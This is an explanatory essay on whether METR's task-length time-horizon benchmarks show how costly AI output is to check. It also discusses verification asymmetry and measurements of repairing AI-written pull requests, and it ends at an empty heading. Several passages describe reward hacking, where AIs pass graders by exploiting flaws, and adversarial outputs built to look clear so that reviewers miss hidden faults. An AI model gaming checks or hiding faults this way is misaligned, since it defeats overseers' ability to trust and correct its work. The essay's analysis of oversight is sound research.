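# Whether Task-Length Benchmarks Show How Hard AI Work Is to Oversee

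## What a time horizon measures and what an overseer needs to know

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that it completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled human needs, so a system with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert a full working day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates is now often cited in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* has likened the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

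Someone supervising AI work needs to know instead how long it takes and how much it costs to check whether the work is right. "Oversight" has many meanings in debates about AI, but here it means only a person deciding whether an AI system's output is good enough to use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a restaurant manager asks an AI system for next month's staff rota. An experienced manager would take three hours to draw it up by hand. This is the *doing time*, which is what the benchmarks mean by task length. The AI produces a rota in a minute. The manager then spends 25 minutes of *checking time* comparing it with the leave requests and with what she knows about who can run the kitchen alone on a Saturday. She finds two evenings without a trained cook and spends another 40 minutes of *repair time* moving people around to fix the rota. She could hand some of the checking to an *automatic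 grader*, a program that marks an output right or wrong without human judgement. A small one could add up everyone's hours and flag any shift with fewer than four names, but it would pass a rota that puts the two newest waiters on the busiest night of the month unless somebody had written a rule against that. Her *verification cost* is everything she spends on establishing that the rota is acceptable, including the 25 minutes, the resources needed to write and run the program, and any harm from the delay while staff wait to hear when they are working.

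The three hours it takes to draw up the rota do not determine the 25 minutes it takes to check it. A larger restaurant's rota might take six hours to draw up and hardly any longer to check, if the program covers most of what can go wrong. Swapping one name for another might take a minute but need half an hour of phone calls to confirm. Benchmarks of AI progress measure doing time, but an overseer has to budget for checking time and verification cost. Whether doing time is a usable guide to them is an empirical question, and the first step is to see how METR arrived at its number.

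### How METR arrives at the number

For METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, a set of software problems, supplied 97 tasks that take humans between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 are single steps of a programmer's work, none longer than 30 seconds. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a human three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster while preserving everything it does.

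Every task has an automatic grader. Some graders return a pass or fail. Others return a score, and METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts any score above it as a success.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they start without prior knowledge of the project. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Failure was common on the longer tasks, and only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench problems succeeded. METR generally leaves out the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's doing time. One very slow attempt raises this kind of average less than it would raise the ordinary mean. Where METR has no usable human time, it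 uses an estimate by a researcher or an expert.

The AI then attempts the same tasks from the same instructions. The original study used about eight runs per task; METR now uses six, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The grader marks each run. The calculation does not include how long the AI takes, and on tasks it completes it is typically several times faster than a human. The time horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, in human hours. METR rejects the common reading that an eight-hour time horizon means the system can work unattended for eight hours.

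The last step turns these results into a curve. For each AI, METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the relation between success and the logarithm of doing time. One way of writing it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's doing time, and h and b are two numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Each doubling of doing time divides the odds of success by the same factor, e to the power b. METR then repeats the whole fit on thousands of random resamplings of the task families, tasks and runs, and the spread of the answers gives the error bars.

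### What the curve leaves out

Take an AI with a time horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6. These are illustrative values and belong to no particular system. With b at 0.6, each halving of the doing time multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The formula gives:

| Doing time | Chance of success | Wrong outputs per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 5 |
| 1 hour | 86% | 14 |
| 4 hours | 65% | 35 |
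| 8 hours | 50% | 50 |
| 32 hours | 23% | 77 |

The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives about 1.6 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the models they tested.

If this AI does a hundred one-hour tasks, about 14 of the outputs will be wrong. The curve doesn't show which 14 or how long it will take to find them, and that time can decide whether using the AI is worthwhile. Suppose two offices each give this AI a hundred such tasks, so the time horizon and task length are the same for both. Each office has a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and each office redoes every wrong output from scratch, which takes an hour per output. In the first office, the reviewer can check an output within five minutes. Checking takes a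 little over eight hours and redoing the wrong outputs takes 14, so the office needs about 22 hours for work that would otherwise have taken 100. In the second office, each output takes 50 minutes to check. Checking takes 83 hours and the total is 97, so the AI saves only about three hours.

An AI with a 50% success rate might succeed on half its attempts at every task, or on every attempt at half the tasks and never on the rest. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If runs were independent and the fitted curve were correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have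 been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

When an AI's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, rerunning it on a task it has just failed will work less often than its headline success rate suggests. But an overseer might learn to anticipate these failures if the tasks have something recognisable in common.

METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. This is sensible for measuring difficulty, but checking time adds up over all thousand problems. An organisation can therefore spend a lot of time on checking even if it never gives its AI a long task.

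### The trend up to late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Its o3, released in spring 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They noted that o3 was above the long-run trend, a possible sign of faster growth from 2024 on.

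Later measurements supported this hint. In early 2026 METR moved to an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the changed or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty graders, or graders that an AI could satisfy without doing the work. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Much of the difference came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter, though neither model had changed.

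The models then began to exceed what the suite could reliably measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with roughly 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 hours as her 80th. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that by March Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

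In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave METR's new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Results were weaker where the work calls for judgement. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

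A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, while the original study's doubling time of 207 days gives a little more than threefold growth. The new figures fit the earlier ones fairly well. As an illustration, a horizon that starts at 12 hours at the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would pass 40 hours, a working week, in August. It would exceed 90 hours by the end of December, more than twice Cotra's 80th percentile for that date.

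Measuring a time horizon takes METR at least a week or two, and the organisation skips some releases, so an overseer cannot count on having one for every new system. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) instead judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. How far benchmark horizons carry over to ordinary work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

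### How precise the figures are

The error bars on any one model's time horizon are wide. TH1.1 puts Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under three hours to just over twelve. Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 study, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

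The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary a lot in how hard they are for an AI. If the suite happens to contain too many easy ones, every model's horizon goes up together, which shifts the trend line but leaves its slope much the same.

Some of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the human task times, which the standard analysis treats as exact. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, included these uncertainties in the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every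 variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

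A time horizon also depends heavily on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tried their method on a few real changes to METR's own code and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AIs succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A team leader who estimates task lengths from how fast her own staff work can be badly wrong. If the same ratio held for her project, an eight-hour time horizon would correspond to between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours of her experienced engineers' time.

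Time horizons also depend on the statistical model used to estimate them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a mistake in how the fit handled regularisation, a technique that holds fitted values back from extremes. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian examine a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of the time a human takes makes a task harder by the same amount. They instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can follow bends in the data, to all 228 tasks and 26 AIs together. The spline was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

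Within that stretch, a task that takes a human half an hour is on average barely harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible models also predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version did, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

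None of this overturns the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human minutes, the trend was almost identical to METR's. The conversion is less reliable. Human time predicts AI difficulty well across the whole suite but poorly between two and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the straight line. That caution applies directly to the much longer tasks that METR added in November. For oversight, the relation between the time it takes to do a task and the time it takes to check it also has to be fitted before anyone can know its shape, just as the relation between human time and AI difficulty did.

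### Why a time horizon is no licence to delegate

Kwa writes in the METR note that a 50% time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean an overseer can hand over every task shorter than that. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. A manager can live with a system that fails one time in seven if wrong outputs are easy to spot, as the office with the five-minute check did. When they are hard to spot, the system has to be right nearly every time, because nobody will catch its errors.

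For the illustrative AI with the eight-hour horizon, the fitted curve gives a 98% horizon of about five minutes and a 99% horizon of about two and a half. An overseer could roughly conclude that a system able to do a day's work half the time may be dependable only on tasks that take a few minutes, but the exact figures are not trustworthy. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the data separately at the top, the middle and the bottom. Better results on very long tasks can therefore change the slope and lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. The 98% and 99% horizons also fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which, on Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, doing time is a poor guide to difficulty.

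Even the 80% horizon, which METR does publish, is in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that it overstates what current systems can do by roughly a factor of ten. According to that paper, METR's figure reflects a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of that length vary, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This objection is not clearly right. On Nguyen and Fithian's account, METR estimates the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, and a curve fitted to pooled results should already reflect the variation in difficulty. Still, a number on which competent people differ by a factor of ten is a poor basis for planning staffing.

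Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. Suppose an AI fails one long task in a hundred and is tested once on each of those 31. It will pass them all about 73% of the time. An AI that fails three in a hundred, and so produces three times as many errors for someone to find, will still pass them all about 39% of the time. A perfect score therefore does little to distinguish the two. With 300 tasks, the AI that fails one in a hundred has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

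Measuring a 99% time horizon would require nearly perfect graders as well as more tasks. If two tasks in every hundred are broken or unfair, no system can score above 98%, and the method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. METR had to change or remove 68 tasks when it moved to TH1.1. The tasks must also be diverse, since a narrow suite may lack the kind that the system fails at in use. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate. That is a reasonable guess about the speed of improvement, but it doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is today.

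Kwa argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more labour. Converting a time horizon into an estimate of time saved would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. He suggests that records of programmers' editing sessions or screen recordings could supply this data.

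METR's task suite cannot show how long a person would need to check the AI's work, because all its tasks are graded automatically. The results record successes, failures and task completion times, but not how long a person would have needed to reach the same verdict as the grader. The choice of tasks probably also makes the AI look more capable than it is. Developers train their models heavily on problems that a program can mark, and Kwa concedes that it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at least somewhat. The cases that take an overseer the most effort are likely to be the ones no program can mark.

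Even METR's own evaluations, which use automatic graders, still need human checking. An AI sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for signs of this by keyword, with language models and by hand, and several people then review every flagged run before the scores are final. In theory, the thousand or so runs in an evaluation take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks and partly because people have to check whether the outputs that passed were right.

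## Working out what checking a task involves

Checking a piece of work can take far less time than doing it, about as much, or far more. The *checking ratio* is checking time divided by doing time. For the restaurant manager's rota, it was 25 minutes divided by three hours, or about 0.14.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes a case where the ratio is practically zero. Someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks someone else to find the primes from the product. No published method can find them in any practical time, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Examples like this have led many people to believe that checking is generally easier than doing. That belief has a respectable source in computer science, but it goes much further than the source supports.

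### Problems whose answers come with a certificate

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a fast checking program V such that

the answer to x is "yes" exactly when some short certificate c makes V(x, c) accept.

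Suppose a courier with 40 addresses wants to know whether any route covers them all in under 100 kilometres. A route that does so is the certificate. Checking it means ticking off the addresses and adding up the distances, while finding it may mean searching through an enormous number of orderings. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, so that their answers are quick to check but not to find.

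Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier than doing in general, because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. If the courier asks whether her route is the *shortest*, the route alone is not enough to answer her. She needs evidence that every other route is at least as long, and nobody knows a short certificate for this that works on every map. The theory also describes how effort grows as problems get larger, but does not estimate how many minutes a particular task will take.

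A certificate is something extra that the solver provides with an answer, and people at work often don't provide one. If a consultant's report says only "move the warehouse to Leeds", it has no certificate, and the client has to rebuild the reasoning before she can judge the recommendation.

Most ordinary work also has no program V, because nobody can write down exactly what would count as a right answer. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) gives the example of shopping for a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't state those values precisely enough for a program to test a fridge against them. Another commenter replied that this isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. If Wentworth could write a formula that scored each fridge, a computer could score them all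 and pick the best, so finding the answer would be as easy as checking it. The reply is correct, and so NP is a poor guide to office work, where the hard part is often defining a right answer.

### Wei's examples and conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of tasks that take less, about the same, or more work to check than to do. Sudokus and crosswords take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can require a search through hundreds of sites, but a proposed answer is often quick to confirm. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing program takes about as much as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and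 broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

For the addition, the checker can redo the sum and compare. When a task has one right answer and the checker can find it, checking need not take longer than redoing the work. That limit doesn't hold when many different outputs would be acceptable, because comparing them doesn't reveal the errors. Two good programmers asked for the same program will write different ones, and the differences don't show which of them has a bug.

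One of Wei's examples is weaker than the rest. He writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. The layperson's check is quick because it covers only part of what the engineers had to get right. She can see that photos load and comments post, but not whether the site leaks private messages or will stay up when a million people log in at once.

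Wei also points out that preparation can make checking faster. Marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases can check any number of solutions quickly. The preparation itself takes time, so its value depends on how many outputs the overseer will use it to check. Suppose an analyst gets a new data-cleaning script from an AI every week and needs half an hour to read each one. If she spends four hours writing tests that cut each check to two minutes, she saves 28 minutes a week and has recovered the four hours by the ninth script. For a single script, the tests would not be worth her time unless the stakes were high.

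His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions for a verifiable task:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
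- Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, as well as passed or failed.

These are requirements for training an AI, and an overseer has different needs. A lawyer approving one contract doesn't need to check thousands at once, and she can accept a check that takes an afternoon. But she needs the check to track the contract's real quality closely, since a fast check that tracks it loosely will let bad contracts through. If Wei's law is even roughly right, AI systems will improve fastest on work that is already easy to check, and their success there will provide little evidence about how hard other work is to oversee.

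### Wentworth's objection and the replies to it

Wentworth argues that checking is not easier than doing in general, and his main counterexample also comes from computer science. Writing a program that halts, or eventually stops, is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but checking whether a given program halts can be impossibly hard. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the same barrier applies to essentially any question about what programs do.

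Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can refuse the ones she can't follow. Suppose she asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches the theorems of arithmetic for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. She can say "try again" until she gets one that obviously halts. Christiano compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

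For much everyday work this is a good answer, and a rough calculation with invented figures shows when it saves time. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a clearly written output and two hours to check an obscure one. She can tell which she has within ten minutes, and getting a new attempt from the AI takes almost no time or money. If 60% of outputs are clear, she spends about 17 minutes per checked output when she sends back the obscure ones, compared with 54 minutes when she checks whatever arrives. If only 2% are clear, sending back the obscure ones takes more than eight hours per checked output, and checking whatever arrives takes about two. Sending them back saves time as long as more than about one output in eleven is clear. It fails completely when no version of the work would be easy to check, as with the bison diet.

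Sending work back also depends on the reviewer knowing that she is unsure. If she feels certain and is wrong, the result is an *escaped defect*, an error that survives checking and reaches whoever uses the work. Wentworth concentrates on this danger in his answer to Christiano, arguing that an adversary will look for outputs that seem clear but aren't, and so will fool both the reviewer and any test she has written. Suppose a reviewer reads ten of 50 files, chosen at random, and recognises any fault she reads. If a careless mistake recurs in ten of the files, she has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. If somebody plants a fault in one file, her chance of seeing it is 20%, and it falls to zero if that person knows which ten she will read and chooses a different one.

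This matters even if an AI system does not intend to deceive, because training that rewards outputs for passing a check favours whatever passes, including work with faults that the check misses. One example is the reward hacking that METR has to search for in its own evaluations.

Christiano had also argued that people believe checking is easier because of ordinary experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that this holds only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. He said hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing one error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful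 chance of catching a fault. They have different standards of checking in mind. A reviewer who may miss one error in five can check the same paper much faster than one who must catch them all.

They come closest to agreement on security flaws. Christiano accepts that finding a flaw hidden somewhere in a large program is very hard, because the attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover all of them. But once someone reports a flaw, confirming it is usually easy. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. This is a strong argument about reported flaws, but it doesn't show that every flaw has been reported, which is what someone about to release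 the software wants to know.

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether software can have flaws that a reviewer would struggle to recognise even after someone pointed them out. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth thinks the absence of harder examples is very weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. In reply, Christiano proposed measuring whether problems take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice in fields where the truth eventually comes out.

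Wentworth's 2024 post extends the argument beyond computing. He suspects that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. For example, a chair and screen can hold his neck at an awkward angle, which he notices only when it starts to hurt. A buyer can easily get someone else to make a thing with properties the buyer can check, but those rarely include all the properties that matter. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. "Checking is easier than doing" doesn't mean that checking is easy, and a fridge's hidden faults count against the claim only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter accused Wentworth of showing only that some properties are hard to check, then claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he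 needed only the weaker claim, because if even one property that people need for their survival is hard to check in an AI system, they can't delegate the work of making the system safe.

Shah is right about the checking ratio, but an overseer has to plan for total hours, which can be high even when the ratio is low. With a ratio of 0.1, a thousand-hour project needs a hundred hours of checking. If one essential property would take another thousand hours to check, the ratio for everything else hardly matters.

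### Five questions to ask about a task

An overseer can turn these arguments into questions to ask before she delegates a task.

1. Does the output claim that one working case exists, or that no bad case exists? One demonstration can settle the former. The latter covers every case, and checking it is expensive unless a program can run through them all.
2. Does a specification exist? If someone can write down in advance what would make the output acceptable, a program can do at least some of the checking.
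3. Can a test be reused? A test that serves a hundred outputs costs each of them a hundredth of the effort of writing it.
4. How long does the world take to answer? Some faults show within seconds, and others only after a year of use.
5. Might the maker hide faults? If so, the overseer can't assume that the parts she hasn't read resemble the parts she has.

It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to write a correct specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, would not do for software what proof does for mathematics, partly because specifications of real programs are so complex. Writing one can take as much work as writing the program. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* adds that a program can fail because it departs from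 its specification or because the specification is wrong about the world. A computer-checked proof can rule out only the first problem. If a hospital's specification gives the wrong maximum dose for children, a program that provably follows it will still be dangerous.

### Applying the questions to five tasks

The checking ratios in this table are rough judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| Task | What the output claims | Specification | Reusable test | Wait for the world's answer | Motive to hide faults | Likely checking ratio |
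|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | This grid works | Complete | Yes | None | None | Far below 1 |
| Database migration | No record is lost or wrongly changed | Nearly complete | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Rare | Below 1 |
| Security review | No serious flaw remains | Partial | For known flaws | Until an attack, if one comes | Possible | Around 1 or above, with no clear end |
| Literature review | Sources are real, fairly reported and complete | Partial | For whether references exist | None | Possible | From well below 1 to above 1 |
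| Research direction | This is better than the alternatives | None | No | Years | Possible | Far above 1 for a firm verdict |

To check a solved sudoku, the overseer confirms that the grid keeps the printed clues and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. That is 27 short checks, however hard the puzzle was. If she also has to check a claim that the puzzle has only one solution, she must rule out every other way of filling the grid, which means working through the puzzle herself.

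If a clinic moves two million patient records from one database to another, checking that no record is lost or wrongly changed means showing that no bad case exists. A program can do this because the list of records is finite. The old database supplies most of the specification, but someone still has to write the rules for fields that are meant to change, such as dates stored in a new format. The clinic can rehearse on a copy and run the same comparison again on the night of the real migration. People mainly have to deal with the rules and with faults that appear late, perhaps when the first monthly report comes out wrong.

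In a security review, the AI reads a system's code and returns a list of flaws. An engineer can often confirm a listed flaw by exploiting it on a test copy. But readers also take the list to mean that the system has no other serious flaws, which confirming the entries can't establish. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure. Even a year without a break-in may mean only that nobody capable has tried. The overseer therefore has to decide when to stop looking for more flaws, and her checking time depends on that decision at least as much as on how long the review took.

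With a literature review, the evidence already exists, so she doesn't have to wait for it, but she has a lot to read. A program can confirm that the cited papers exist, but usually a person has to judge whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. At an invented six minutes per reference, checking a review with 80 references takes eight hours, not counting the time needed to look for important papers it missed. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now produce a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes up hours of reviewers' time. Eight hours is extremely long compared with the AI's own working time, but the checking ratio uses the time a person would need to write the same review. That might be weeks, so eight hours is modest by comparison.

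An experienced scientist might take an afternoon to choose a research direction. Her head of department could read and approve the proposal in 20 minutes, so the recorded checking time would be short, but the head would have learned only that the idea sounds plausible. A comment under Wentworth's post lists ideas that looked good until people had built them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and pigeon-guided bombs, and in some cases the problems took decades to emerge. Reaching a firm verdict on a research direction can require carrying out the whole research programme. Most of the checking then consists of running experiments and waiting for results, which a record of the reviewer's hours would miss.

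Task length is not one of the five questions, and their answers can differ completely between tasks that take the same time to do. Suppose a large logic puzzle, a rewrite of somebody's undocumented code and a proposal for a new diet each take a skilled person eight hours. Checking might take five minutes for the puzzle, eight hours for the code and several years for the diet. A longer task can be quicker to check than a shorter one if the extra hours went into writing tests or setting out the evidence. So checking time can't be worked out from doing time alone. Doing time might still predict checking time fairly well across the work that people actually give to AI systems, but finding out requires timing people while they check.

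## Measuring the time it takes to check and repair AI-written software

Software is a convenient field for measuring how long checking takes, because programmers already check each other's work every day. Someone who wants to change a shared project submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits that others can read and comment on. Open-source projects, whose code is public, have maintainers who keep the project in working order. They either merge the pull request, which makes the edits part of the project, or ask for changes. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so maintainers review human and AI work through the same process.

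Researchers have mostly studied what reviewers decide, and much less often how long they take to decide it. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, notes that programmers' tools do not yet widely record review time for each piece of AI output. The existing studies each measure part of the checking ratio, and an overseer has to know which part.

### Choosing a reviewer, a standard and a clock

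Suppose, with invented figures, that a maintainer opens an AI-written pull request on Monday. She reads for 12 minutes and asks a question. The answer arrives within the hour, but she doesn't return to the pull request until Wednesday, when she reads for five more minutes, spends four minutes renaming a confusing function and merges the change. Her checking time is 17 minutes and her repair time is four. If writing the change herself would have taken an hour, the checking ratio is 0.28. In the project's log, however, the pull request was open for two days and received nine comments, eight from automated tools. An analyst who took the two days as checking time would get a ratio of 48.

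The results also depend on who reviews the code. A maintainer who knows the code will usually read it faster than a stranger and notice more. Knowing that an AI wrote it may make her more or less suspicious than usual, so careful researchers hide the author from her, which is called blinding. They also have to decide what counts as acceptable. They could require only that the code pass a set of tests, or they could use the stricter standard of whether the maintainer would merge it, which includes whether other people will be able to read and maintain it. They have to time rejected submissions as well as accepted ones, since both take up the overseer's time.

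### Repairing what an agent submits

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was an early attempt to measure how many minutes it takes to repair AI-written code. The researchers took 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues and passed the human author's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

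The researchers also read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial further work. Each had faults in at least three of five areas: core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. Only four had passed the human author's tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core functionality wrong.

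For each submission, the researchers estimated how long a person would need to bring it up to standard. The average was 42 minutes across all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, each of which needed at least 15 minutes. Writing a change from scratch took 78 minutes on average, so repair would take a little over half as long across all submissions and a third as long for those that had passed.

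METR itself says these figures are very rough. The repair times are estimates, because nobody made the repairs. The estimators were not the original authors, and they could compare the AI's work against the finished human solution, which an overseer normally lacks. The average covers four runs, so a fifth could shift it a lot. The figures cover only repair, and METR gives no figure for how long the reading took.

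These figures allow a rough calculation of how long checking could take before the agent stopped saving time. When writing a change takes 78 minutes and repairing the agent's version takes 42, the agent saves time only if prompting and checking together take less than 36 minutes. If prompting took no time, that 36-minute limit would be a checking ratio of 0.46.

The repair times might also be easy to reduce, because METR used a basic agent and a single reminder about documentation might fix some of the faults. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and demand more documentation and testing than many companies would.

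### Asking the maintainers

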